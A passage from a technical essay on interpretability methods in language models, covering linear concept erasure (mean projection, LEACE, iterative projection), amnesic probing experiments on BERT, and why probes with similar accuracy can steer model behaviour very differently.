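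The later rounds also did more damage. Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words before and after applying each method. The iterative method replaced 43 of these 120 neighbours, while mean projection replaced eight.

Roger found the same contrast in language models. Deleting a CCS direction had lowered accuracy on UnifiedQA by one percentage point, but when he deleted the direction between the average activations of true and false statements, accuracy fell to about 50%, both for new CCS probes and for probes trained with labels. He took this to mean that a single direction contains all the linearly available information about truth.

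The direction that does the most damage when deleted can be a mediocre classifier, so "contains" is misleading here. In the earlier example with a mean difference of (3, 1) and variances of 9 and 0.1, the mean difference has an AUROC of only 0.78, against 0.99 for the Fisher discriminant. If we delete the Fisher discriminant, the remaining direction still has an AUROC of 0.76. Deleting the mean difference does more damage, because the class means coincide along the remaining direction, (1, −3), and the AUROC falls to 0.5.

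### The theorem behind LEACE

These results follow from a theorem in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023). For data with any distribution and a convex loss such as the logistic loss, a linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if the classes have different means.

In the first half of the proof, both classes have the same mean μ, and so the same average score, w·μ + b. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over each class is at least the loss at that score, so the probe can't have a lower loss than a constant prediction of w·μ + b. In the second half, the means differ. At zero weights and the best constant guess, the slope of the logistic loss with respect to w is proportional to μ₁ − μ₀, so a small step along the mean difference lowers the loss.

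A linear edit of the activations guards a two-class concept against linear probes if and only if it maps the difference between the class means to zero. Removing one dimension is always enough, no matter how many dimensions the activations have or how many perpendicular probes one could train. With k classes, removing at most k − 1 dimensions is enough.

Many edits satisfy this condition, and Belrose and colleagues looked for the one that changes the activations least. For two classes, their solution (LEACE) simplifies to

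x′ = x − s(x) Δμ, with s(x) = Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹(x − μ) / (Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δμ)

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance of all the activations together. The score s(x) is that of the Fisher discriminant, rescaled and shifted. LEACE thus measures the concept along the best direction for detecting it and then moves the activation along the mean difference. Mean projection uses the mean difference for both steps, and iterative projection uses the probe direction for both.

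In the example with a mean difference of (3, 1) and equally sized classes, mean projection moves the activations by a mean squared distance of 10.6, measured around the overall mean, while LEACE moves them by 3.4. The mean difference points mostly along the noisy first coordinate, so mean projection also deletes a lot of variation unrelated to the label.

The theorem covers the average convex loss, not accuracy or AUROC. Suppose one class has nine examples at 1 and one at −9, and the other has nine at −1 and one at 9. Both means are zero, so the best weight for logistic regression is zero, but a threshold at zero classifies 90% of the examples correctly, and the AUROC is 0.81. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC can be above chance even when the class means are equal. Ravfogel and colleagues had defined linear guarding in terms of accuracy, which is a stricter requirement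 here.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues also propose using a multidimensional median, because outliers can pull the mean away from most of the examples. They prove that using the median guarantees a minimum number of errors after the deletion, but with 7,500 words per class in 300 dimensions that minimum is only 25, and finding the median takes a lot of computation. The means worked well enough on GloVe.

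Nonlinear classifiers can also use differences between classes that have equal means. The small neural network that reached 85.0% after 35 rounds of iterative projection reached 81.6% after one mean projection. For example, if two Gaussian classes have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 3 along some coordinate, one can classify 74% of the examples correctly by their distance from the mean, and more such coordinates would raise this percentage. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) therefore combines LEACE with deleting up to two directions along which the class covariances differ most. It then trains a small neural network to detect what is left of the concept and adjusts each activation to make the network less accurate, retraining the network every eight rounds.

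Avitan and colleagues restrict each adjustment to directions in which nearby unedited activations vary, and give more weight to the directions that vary more. In experiments that included 13 language models, this gave a better balance between removing the concept and preserving other concepts than equivalent adjustments without the restriction. This result fits the problem with iterative projection, which tends to delete directions in which the activations hardly vary.

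The surviving nonlinear information matters only if later layers can use it. Belrose and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode features in linear subspaces, which would make linear erasure sufficient in many cases. But a transformer's later layers are nonlinear, so they may still be able to use the concept after linear erasure. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier from detecting the concept without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

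### Erasure depends on the dataset

An erasure fitted on one dataset may fail on another. In the earlier example where true sentences are also longer, the mean difference is (2, 1), and deleting it leaves the direction (1, −2), which doesn't distinguish true from false sentences in that dataset. In the second dataset, where true sentences are shorter, the mean difference is (2, −1), and the remaining direction has an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.94 for the best probe before the deletion. Truth can still be decoded because the first dataset contained no information on how to tell truth and length apart, not because the model has a second copy of truth.

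A concept removed from a dataset as a whole can also remain decodable within a subset of it. Ravfogel and colleagues note that one might remove gender from a whole collection of biographies but still predict it among the nurses, because the class means have to match only across the whole collection. In some of their experiments, they therefore trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

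Evaluating an erasure on the examples used to fit it can also be misleading. In *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (Johansson, 2024), accuracy after the erasure was often far below chance. To see why, suppose mean projection has made the two class means identical, and we now hold out one example. The mean of its own class moves slightly away from it, while the mean of the other class stays where it was. A classifier that assigns the example to the nearest mean therefore misclassifies it. The same happens with every example that doesn't coincide exactly with the mean, so if none do, accuracy in leave-one-out cross-validation is zero.

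Johansson could often recover the original labels completely by grouping examples that were as dissimilar as possible, particularly when there were many more dimensions than examples. This worked even when the labels were random, because the erasure itself had encoded them in the arrangement of the data. To check whether an erasure worked, one therefore has to fit it on one set of examples and test it on another.

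The estimated mean difference is not exact on new examples, so removing it leaves part of the true mean difference. For the reasoning probes, the earlier table gives an estimated cosine of 0.96 between mean differences from separate samples. Each would then have a cosine of about 0.98 with the true mean difference, so removing one would leave about 20% of the true difference's length. This remainder matters less than its size suggests, because errors in the mean are largest in the dimensions with the most variance, where a small shift is hard to detect. With few examples, however, it may allow a new probe to do somewhat better than chance.

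### Is the concept stored more than once?

In the discussion of Roger's experiment, the mathematician Alex Mennen gave an example in which the result depends on which directions are removed. Suppose each of n coordinates equals the same quantity X plus a little independent noise. X can then be decoded almost perfectly along any of n perpendicular directions, one per coordinate. If n is 1,000, deleting 20 coordinates one at a time leaves 99% of the length of the mean difference. But a single deletion along (1, 1, …, 1), which subtracts the average of all the coordinates from each of them, removes X completely.

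Mennen calls such data redundant, because many coordinates carry the same information. Roger prefers to call it non-redundant, because deleting one direction removes that information. They agree about the geometry and differ only over the word. If we rotate the space so that the first axis points along (1, 1, …, 1), the same points have one coordinate that contains X and 999 that contain only noise. The number of copies therefore depends on which axes we choose. It would be a fact about the network only if different components computed or read the copies separately, which no experiment with labelled activations alone can show.

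The theorem also implies that a successful deletion doesn't show how many truth-like features a model has. Making the class means equal defeats linear probes trained with a convex loss whether there is one such feature or fifty. In the example with truth and length, one deletion defeats linear probes even though there are two separate features. Burns took the result of the mean-difference deletion to suggest that there is functionally just one truth-like feature, but several features could give the same result. Another reader made the same objection to Roger, saying that the result may reflect linear algebra more than language models. Roger correctly replied that outliers can make the deletion fail, but that depends on how the data are distributed and doesn't show how many features there are.

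Mennen's analysis also explains the GloVe result. Suppose a label depends only on v·x, as the gender labels depended on the component along "he" minus "she". If the vectors have covariance Σ, the direction to delete is Σv rather than v, because w·x is uncorrelated with v·x whenever w is perpendicular to Σv. If the data are Gaussian, uncorrelated scores are also independent, so deleting Σv removes nonlinear information about the label too. The mean difference between words with high and low values of v·x then also points along Σv, which is why one mean projection could do what ten hand-picked directions couldn't.

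More recent work on language models still treats a successful second probe as evidence of richer structure. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and racial hatred, with ten harmful prompts for each and ten ordinary prompts for comparison. They deleted each probe's direction and trained a new probe on the edited activations. The new probes were also highly accurate, so the researchers infer that each kind of harm may have a nonlinear representation.

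The second probes were linear too, so their accuracy can't be evidence for nonlinearity. We would expect that accuracy if the first deletion left most of the mean difference in place, which is likely with so few prompts. Shah and colleagues also found that, at every layer, a single direction accounted for at least 84% of the total squared length of the 55 new weight vectors, which supports this explanation. They describe it as a second shared direction perpendicular to the first. All 55 probes had to separate harmful questions from ordinary instructions, so the second direction could be what remains of a mean difference that they all share. Comparing the direction with the class means would test this.

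### Does the network use what was removed?

Many studies delete a concept to find out whether a model uses it. Elazar and colleagues named this approach amnesic probing in 2021. They removed a property such as part of speech with iterative projection and measured how much worse the model got at predicting words. The inference depends on the projection removing the whole concept and little else. But iterative projection may leave most of the mean difference in place for many rounds while destroying unrelated information, as Kumar and colleagues also found.

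Belrose and colleagues repeated such an experiment on BERT, an older language model with 768-dimensional activations, and reached a different conclusion. They removed 18 part-of-speech categories, one layer at a time. After 20 rounds, iterative projection had deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the categories better than by guessing the most common one. LEACE deleted only 17 dimensions. The damage to BERT's predictions was greatest at layer 6 with iterative projection, but with LEACE it was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. If LEACE is the better guide, a study using iterative projection would have placed BERT's use of parts of speech five layers too early.

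Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) did the most complete re-run, in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They removed three properties from BERT: grammatical relations between words (41 classes), fine-grained parts of speech (45) and coarse parts of speech (12). As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. If BERT uses a property, removing it should lower accuracy more than the random deletions do. BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly when nothing was removed and the words were visible in the input. The table gives its accuracy in percent after each removal, with the random control in brackets.

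| Property removed | Iterative projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

For two of the three properties, iterative projection did less harm than random deletions, so its results provide no evidence that BERT uses those properties. It had applied 779 and 765 projections in a space of 768 dimensions, which left hardly anything in either case. Mean projection and LEACE deleted at most 45 directions. Deleting that many random directions had almost no effect, but using these two methods to remove the properties had a clear effect. The pattern was the same when BERT had to predict words hidden from the input.

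The iterative result also varied between studies. In the original work, accuracy fell to 12.3% after fine-grained part-of-speech information was removed, compared with 56.5% after random deletions, which seemed to show that BERT relies on that information. In the re-run, the random deletions lowered accuracy more than the targeted removal did. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference largely to starting weights and seeds, which affect how many rounds the method needs. More rounds mean more random deletions in the control, so changing the seed can reverse the conclusion.

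Giving the correct labels back to the model raised its accuracy to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE for all three properties, but only to 87% and 92% after iterative projection for the first two. This suggests that iterative projection also destroyed other information, which the labels couldn't replace. The check is less precise for mean projection and LEACE, because 97% exceeds the intact model's accuracy, so the labels must have supplied more information than the removal took away.

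Mean projection and LEACE are both designed to remove all the linear information about a property, but they affect the model differently. For grammatical relations, accuracy dropped by 14.6 points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE. For coarse parts of speech, it dropped by 7.3 and 3.9. About half of mean projection's effect in these two cases may therefore come from deleting other information along with the property. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with mean projection because it is simpler, but LEACE seems safer for estimating how strongly a model relies on a property.

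The gap is larger when one erases a property at every layer. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information this way in several language models, using LEACE and an older method that also equalizes the class means but doesn't correct for correlations between coordinates. In LLaMA-7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with the older method, while deleting random directions had no measurable effect. They conclude that with the older method alone, they would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

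Even LEACE's smaller effect isn't necessarily due to the concept alone. If true sentences are longer in the dataset, erasing "truth" also erases some of the information about length. If the model then performs worse, it may have been relying on either.

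## Do equally accurate probes have the same effect on the model's behaviour?

Probes that classify almost equally well can differ severalfold in how strongly they steer a model. For truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a direction with an AUROC of 0.954 had about 3.5 times the effect of one with an AUROC of 0.960.

### What a small push does

Let f(x) measure some behaviour as a function of the activation x at one layer, such as the log-odds that the model refuses a request. If we add a small multiple a of a direction w to the activation, the behaviour changes by

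f(x + a·w) − f(x) ≈ a (g·w)

where g is the gradient of f at x, the vector that lists how fast f changes with each coordinate. A push along g has the largest effect for its length. A push perpendicular to g has none, and a push at more than 90° to g has the opposite effect.

Probe training doesn't constrain g·w. If all the later layers of the network were replaced, the activations at this layer and labels such as "true" or "harmful" would stay the same, so training would return the same probe, even though g could now be any vector. Labels that record what the model did, such as whether it refused, do depend on the later layers, but they only show which activations go with which behaviour, not how the behaviour would change if the activations were artificially pushed.

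The directions (1, 0) and (1, 10) from the earlier two-coordinate example classify almost equally well. Suppose only the first coordinate drives the behaviour, so that g = (1, 0). The second direction, scaled to length one, is about (0.1, 0.995), so a push along it has about a tenth of the effect of an equally long push along the first. If g is (1, −1) instead, the effects are 1 and about −0.9, so pushes along the two directions change the behaviour in opposite ways even though the probes agree on nearly every example.

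A larger step can make up for a weak effect, but it may take the activations far outside their usual range. Moving the first coordinate by 1 along (1, 10) moves the second by 10, a thousand times its standard deviation of 0.01. The later layers have never received such activations in training, so the linear approximation may no longer hold.

The effect of a push also depends on the units of the coordinates. If we divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before training, the same probe has the weights (1, 0.1). A push along these weights in the rescaled coordinates moves the original activation along (1, 0.001), which has almost the full effect when g = (1, 0). The probe gives the same scores in both coordinate systems, but the push is ten times as effective in the rescaled one. This is because weights and pushes transform in opposite ways. If a coordinate's values become a hundred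 times as large, its weight must be a hundred times as small to give the same score, while a push must be a hundred times as large to have the same effect.

Sadeghi and Becker used a linear map between models' activations to carry directions from one model to another, and found that the steering effect depended on whether they mapped a direction as a push or as a probe. When they mapped Gemma's mean differences for truthfulness and sentiment as pushes, these steered Llama and Qwen 62% to 81% as strongly as those models' own mean differences. When they mapped them as if they were probes, the effect was between −13% and 7% of that of the models' own mean differences.

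### What the later layers respond to

In real language models, most directions have little effect on the output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how strongly the expression of a concept responds to a push. They define f as the total probability of all next tokens that express the concept, and show that a small push along v changes it by approximately

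σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

The matrix J maps a change in the activation to changes in the tokens' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The vector r has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviations σ and the correlation are computed over all tokens, weighted by their current probability.

The first factor, which Shafran and Geva call capacity, measures how much the push changes the output. The correlation, or alignment, measures whether the push favours the right tokens. The remaining factor, responsiveness, doesn't depend on the direction. If the tokens for the concept have total probability P, responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), so it is about 16 times as large at P = 0.5 as at P = 0.001. The effects of two directions at the same activation can therefore differ only through capacity and alignment, and neither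 includes the probe's accuracy.

Capacity is concentrated in very few dimensions. Shafran and Geva computed the effective number of directions to which the output is sensitive in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The median was between 23 and 47, or about 1% of the dimensions. A probe direction can easily lie mostly outside this set. Across 50 concepts, linear probes had 38% more capacity than random directions, and mean differences had 26% more than the probes.

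When Shafran and Geva pushed activations along mean differences in thousands of web texts, the concept became less likely rather than more likely where alignment was low. Where alignment and responsiveness were high but capacity was low, the effect was 84% smaller than where all three were high. The gradient depends on the text, so the effect of even a single direction varies between texts.

Near the end of the network, one can estimate the effect of steering without computing a gradient. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) multiplies the steering direction by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final activation into logits. If this product favours the target token, steering makes the token more likely. In tests on 24 families of concepts, some concepts were present in the activations but could not be decoded with the unembedding. Steering had no effect on them until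 late layers, such as layer 22 in a Gemma model. The method does not account for how the layers between the steered layer and the unembedding change the added vector, so its estimates are better at late layers than at early ones.

The effect of a push can depend heavily on which layers it is applied to. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that pushing along probe weights at a single layer didn't change the model's behaviour. Probes detected the push for a few layers before it faded. Repeating the push at a range of layers made it persist to the output. The paper attributes the fading to self-repair, in which later layers undo the change.

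Underdetermination could produce the same fading without any repair. A push stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, but a probe trained a few layers later has its own weight vector. If that vector has a low cosine similarity with the first probe's, the later probe's score hardly changes even though the push is still there. In either case, a single-layer push could fail even if the model uses the concept.

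### Why the best detector can be a weak push

The best probe may steer badly because some of its weights are there only to cancel noise. Suppose the first coordinate of the activations is the sum of a concept c and some noise n, and the second coordinate is n/10, with no information about the concept. The best probe is (1, −10), since

(c + n) − 10 · (n/10) = c

recovers the concept exactly. The mean difference points along (1, 0), because the classes differ only in the first coordinate. If the later layers use the first coordinate alone, a push along the best probe has a tenth of the effect of an equally long push along the mean difference. The large weight of −10 helps the probe to subtract the noise, but adding the weight vector to an activation mostly changes the noise coordinate.

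Sadeghi and Becker state this more generally, following Haufe and colleagues' work on brain imaging. For the Fisher discriminant, the activation pattern described earlier (the weights multiplied by the covariance of the activations) is proportional to the mean difference.

We might also expect the mean difference to steer well, because adding it moves the average activation without the concept towards the average activation with it, into a region that the later layers normally process. But it may not, because the gradient can point in a different direction. The mean difference also includes everything else that distinguishes the two classes, so adding it may change the behaviour through a correlate such as sentence length.

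Early comparisons agreed with this expectation. According to Sadeghi and Becker, both Marks and Tegmark, in their work on the geometry of truth, and Li and colleagues (2023) found that the mean difference can steer better than a trained probe. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison of steering and detection methods on two Gemma-2 models, with 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. They trained on 144 examples per concept and had another language model grade the steered answers on how well they included the concept, followed the instruction and remained fluent. Sadeghi and Becker take this result to show that the mean difference and a trained probe can detect equally well but have different effects when used to steer the model.

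Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength separately for each method and concept. This is a sensible way to find out which method works best, but the two directions may then disturb the model by different amounts, so it is hard to attribute differences in their effects to the directions alone.

### From the discriminant to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by comparing directions at a fixed side effect. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer slightly before the middle of each network. For each model and concept, they built 14 directions, ranging from an adjusted Fisher discriminant to the mean difference, by increasing the constant added to the within-class covariance. They expressed this constant in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

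To measure the side effect, they applied each push to 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia and computed how much it changed the model's next-token predictions, as an average Kullback–Leibler divergence. They then compared the directions' steering effects at the same small divergence, so that a direction couldn't look better merely because it disrupted the model more, at least on neutral text.

The truthfulness data came from TruthfulQA. The steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. The sentiment probes were trained on Yelp reviews. Each steering prompt was cut after 24 words and followed by "Overall, the experience was". The effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones.

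The best probes had constants close to τ and AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference had AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering was strongest with much larger constants, between 10τ and 316τ. The table gives the steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. In the last column, the probe and the steering prompt used matched texts.

| Concept and model | τ | 10τ | 100τ | τ, matched texts |
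|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 0.54 |

For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe had 0.99 to 1.11 times the effect of the mean difference. This probe used a constant of 3τ in Llama and Qwen and τ in Gemma. An intermediate direction, chosen on one set of held-out reviews and tested on another, had more effect than either, exceeding the mean difference by 27% to 56%.

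In Gemma, the mean-difference direction was hardly better than chance as a detector, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. Yet it steered truthfulness about as strongly as the mean-difference direction in Qwen, which had a much higher AUROC. A poor AUROC therefore doesn't rule out using a direction for steering.

Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether a simple version of the gradient argument predicts these effects. They assumed the behaviour responds only to the part of the push along the mean difference. The relative effect of a direction w is then its cosine with the mean difference, multiplied by how much harder one can push along w than along the mean difference before reaching the permitted side effect. With small constants, the cosines were between 0.25 and 0.46 and one could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, so the predicted effects were weak.

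For truthfulness in Qwen, the predictions for the three constants in the table were 0.33, 0.79 and 1.11, close to the measured values of 0.25, 0.80 and 1.12. The predictions were much too low in Gemma, where the prediction for truthfulness at 10τ was 0.53 and the measured value was 1.07. Sadeghi and Becker report correlations of at least 0.91 between predicted and measured effects across the 14 directions in every case. But two curves that both start low and level off can easily correlate highly even when the predictions are far too low, as they were in Gemma. Where the predictions are too low, parts of the push perpendicular to the mean difference also seem to change the behaviour, so the mean difference is not the gradient.

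### Do the results depend on the layer and the text?

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. For probing and for steering, they identified the range of directions within one standard error of the best one, then checked whether the steering range lay closer to the mean difference than the probing range did. It did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although the ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was layer 4 of Llama for truthfulness, where the mean difference had no steering effect. The 60 results are far from independent, since they come from only three models and two concepts, but they make it unlikely that the choice of layer explains the difference.

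Across layers, too, a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to the effect of steering. In Llama, the best truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.960 at layer 14 and 0.937 at layer 28. But the effect of steering along the mean difference on the true answer's advantage fell from 0.333 nats (natural-log units) at layer 14 to 0.011 at layer 28, even though the permitted side effect was nearly five times as large at layer 28. Even the best steering direction at layer 28 had an effect of only 0.053 nats. After layer 28, the model has only three layers left in which to use information about truth.

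Steering for sentiment didn't fade like this. The effect in Llama was 0.85 at layer 14 and 1.14 at layer 28. This may be because the sentiment test compares the probabilities of particular words, which a push near the output can raise directly through the unembedding. Choosing the answer to a question probably takes more computation.

The texts made more difference than the layers. In the main experiments, the sentiment probe was trained on review excerpts of up to 120 words, while the steering prompt contained 24 words plus the closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker therefore trained a second set of probes on the steering prompts. For both concepts in all three models, the best steering directions were still closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. But a sentiment direction with a constant of τ now steered only 22% to 54% as strongly as the mean difference, compared with 76%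 to 100% before. The advantage of an intermediate direction over the mean difference disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

The mismatch between texts may therefore explain much of the sentiment probes' apparently good steering. But in the matched experiment, the best sentiment probes in all three models had constants above τ. In Llama, the best constant rose from 3τ to 32τ, so the 22% figure is for a direction some way from the best detector.

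Matching the texts had the opposite effect on truthfulness in Gemma. The direction at τ, which was among the best probes, steered 0.64 times as strongly as the mean difference before matching and 1.3 times as strongly after. The ratio rose mainly because removing an instruction from the steering prompt cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19 nats. A statement such as "the probe steers half as well as the mean difference" therefore holds for a particular prompt, and changing the prompt can reverse the ranking.

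The probe and the mean difference had more similar effects for a third concept, whether the model can answer a question correctly. Sadeghi and Becker asked the models 4,000 factual questions, allowed "I don't know" as an answer, and built directions that distinguish questions the model could answer correctly from those it couldn't. They steered towards "unknown" and measured how often the models declined to answer questions they had previously answered wrongly and inconsistently. In Llama, this share rose by 44 percentage points with the mean difference and 32 with the probe. In Qwen it rose by 30 and 28 points, and in Gemma by 18 with both. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points respectively.

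All of these directions come from a formula, and Sadeghi and Becker limit their conclusions to directions of this kind. A trained logistic probe can point in a different direction. For truthfulness and sentiment, they measured changes in likelihoods rather than in what the model wrote, and a direction can shift the likelihoods without changing the model's answer.

### Steering a model to follow the system prompt

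Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along trained probes to try to make it obey the system prompt more often when the user asked for something incompatible. Without steering, it obeyed in only 10% of cases. They counted how often it obeyed on four pairs of conflicting instructions: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings" as the first word. Each instruction in a pair appeared in the system prompt in half of the tests.

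They excluded broken output, because a model that is steered too strongly can satisfy a simple automatic check by accident. With one probe, the check counted 27.6% of responses as obeying the system prompt, but 98.3% of all responses were repetition loops. Among unbroken responses, compliance was 0.132 without steering.

At layer 12, the Fisher discriminant separated the two outcomes best, but pushing along it raised compliance only to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. The most effective direction, the average of four logistic probes (one for each pair of instructions), raised compliance to 0.530.

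The Fisher discriminant's failure is what one would expect from Sadeghi and Becker's results. Balp-Straffon and colleagues added a constant of one millionth to the covariance. Sadeghi and Becker found an average within-class variance, τ, of about 0.01 two layers later in the same Llama model. If the activations were on the same scale in both studies, the constant was roughly τ/10,000, so the discriminant put very large weights on dimensions that hardly vary. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker found almost no steering effect at any constant below about τ/10.

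At a strength of 5, the four separate probes reached compliance rates between 0.11 and 0.26, while their average reached 0.395. Suppose each probe has a cosine of 0.5 with a shared direction that drives the behaviour, and the remaining components of the probes are perpendicular to one another. The average then has a cosine of 0.76 with the shared direction, so a push along the average moves the activation about 1.5 times as far in that direction as a push of the same length along a single probe. This could explain at least part of the gain.

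A single logistic probe trained on all the conflicts together also had a weaker effect than the average direction, although Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the two directions as close in cosine similarity. They attribute the weaker effect to the conflicts with the largest shifts in activation, which dominated the pooled probe. Two directions with a high cosine similarity can have different effects if only a small part of each vector lies along the gradient. For example, if one direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the gradient, a second direction with a cosine of 0.9 to the first can have any cosine with the gradient between −0.25 and 0.61.

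The average probe may not be purely a direction for obeying the system prompt. Compliance reached 0.85 when the system prompt asked for plain text and the user asked for JSON, but stayed at its lowest level when the requests were swapped. In the tense conflict, compliance was 0.95 one way round and almost zero the other. A direction purely for obedience should raise compliance in both cases, so part of the probe's effect may have been to favour certain kinds of text.

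Some of the measured compliance was also spurious. The automatic check counted a response as present tense if it contained few past-tense verbs, so it could also pass the future-tense answers that the steered model sometimes gave. For example, the model answered a question about how to save money with a list of things the user would never be able to afford. The 0.530 figure may therefore be somewhat too high, though the gap between it and 0.156 is probably too large for this to explain.

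### How equal were the accuracies?

On the full set of 41 conflicts, the three types of probe that Balp-Straffon and colleagues call "classification-equivalent" had best balanced accuracies ranging from 0.81 for the mean difference to 0.97 for the Fisher discriminant. These peaks were at layers as far apart as 14 and 26. A classifier given only the conflicting instructions, their wording and which one was in the system prompt reached 0.80. The mean difference did barely better, so its accuracy is weak evidence that it detects anything about how the model resolves the conflict.

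The low cosines between the three directions therefore don't come from equally good probes. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also didn't steer along the mean difference, and don't report the accuracy of the average probe that steered best. Their experiment shows that the direction with the best separation can steer much worse than another direction at the same layer, but it doesn't show how much the effects differ when accuracy is held constant. They steered only one model, using four of the 41 conflicts.

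Two neighbouring directions in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments were more closely matched in accuracy. For truthfulness at layer 14 of Llama, the direction with a constant of τ had an AUROC of 0.960, and the one at 10τ had an AUROC 0.0065 lower. This difference was nearly three times its standard error, but few people would choose between two detectors on the basis of it. The distance between the classes, d′, was about 4% smaller for the 10τ direction. But at the same side effect, the 10τ direction steered 3.5 times as strongly (0.74 against 0.21 times the effect of the mean difference).

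Shafran and Geva compared two kinds of trained probe with fairly similar accuracy. They restricted one kind to the 128 dimensions in which pushing the activations changes the output most, by projecting the probe's weights back into those dimensions after each training step. The restricted probes had a median accuracy across concepts of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. To compare steering, they scored the generated text for fluency and for expressing the concept, using the best strength for each direction. The restricted probes steered better, with a median improvement over ordinary probes of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama.

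The restricted probe used only about 3% of the available dimensions and lost 3.4 percentage points of accuracy, which suggests a very flat optimum. Its 128 dimensions came from derivatives of the model's output, not from the labels, and ordinary probe training never uses those derivatives. Still, the loss in accuracy is not negligible, and the restricted probes often steered no better than the mean difference, which needs no derivatives.

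*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that steering along the mean difference was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along it. Good separation may indicate that the model represents the behaviour along a consistent direction, which would make it easier to steer. But the comparison used one method of finding directions across many behaviours, so it doesn't show that the direction with the best separation for a single behaviour is also the best one for steering it.

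None of these studies selected probes for equal accuracy. An experiment could do so by training many probes on the same layer and examples, varying the seed, the penalty and the training method, and keeping those with practically the same held-out AUROC. It could then steer along each probe's direction on several prompts, adjusting the strength so that the side effects are equal, with random directions as a control. This would show how much the effects of equally accurate trained probes typically vary, whereas the pair of directions from Sadeghi and Becker shows only that the effects can differ a great deal.

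## Is the direction that changes behaviour itself unique?

When several probes are equally accurate, steering with each of them can eliminate many candidates for the model's own direction, since a direction that the later layers don't use should have no effect. But steering doesn't single one out, because vectors that point in clearly different directions can have nearly the same effect on behaviour.

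### Adding a vector that has no effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument for steering vectors of any origin. For one prompt, let J again be the matrix that maps a small change in the activation to changes in the logits, with a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each of the d dimensions. If there is a vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, then

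J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v + v₀ steers just as v does. The same is true of v plus any multiple of v₀, so one such vector is enough to give infinitely many steering vectors that point in different directions and have the same effect. The argument has the same form as the earlier one about probes with too few examples, with the rows of J in place of the training activations.

Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that steering can control a model without revealing what any direction represents. They extend this to every method that tests claims about representations only through the model's output.

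Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof doesn't establish equivalence by their definition, which requires two vectors to give the same outputs for every prompt and every steering strength. J changes with the prompt, so a v₀ that has no effect on one prompt may well affect another. The proof also covers only pushes small enough for the linear approximation to hold, as they acknowledge.

### How close to zero, and for how many prompts?

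J may not send any nonzero vector exactly to zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, J has 128,256 rows, one per token in the vocabulary, and 4,096 columns, one per dimension, and a matrix with so many more rows than columns need not have a null vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the effective rank of J, the number of singular values above some threshold, is below d. But directions below the threshold can still have a weak effect.

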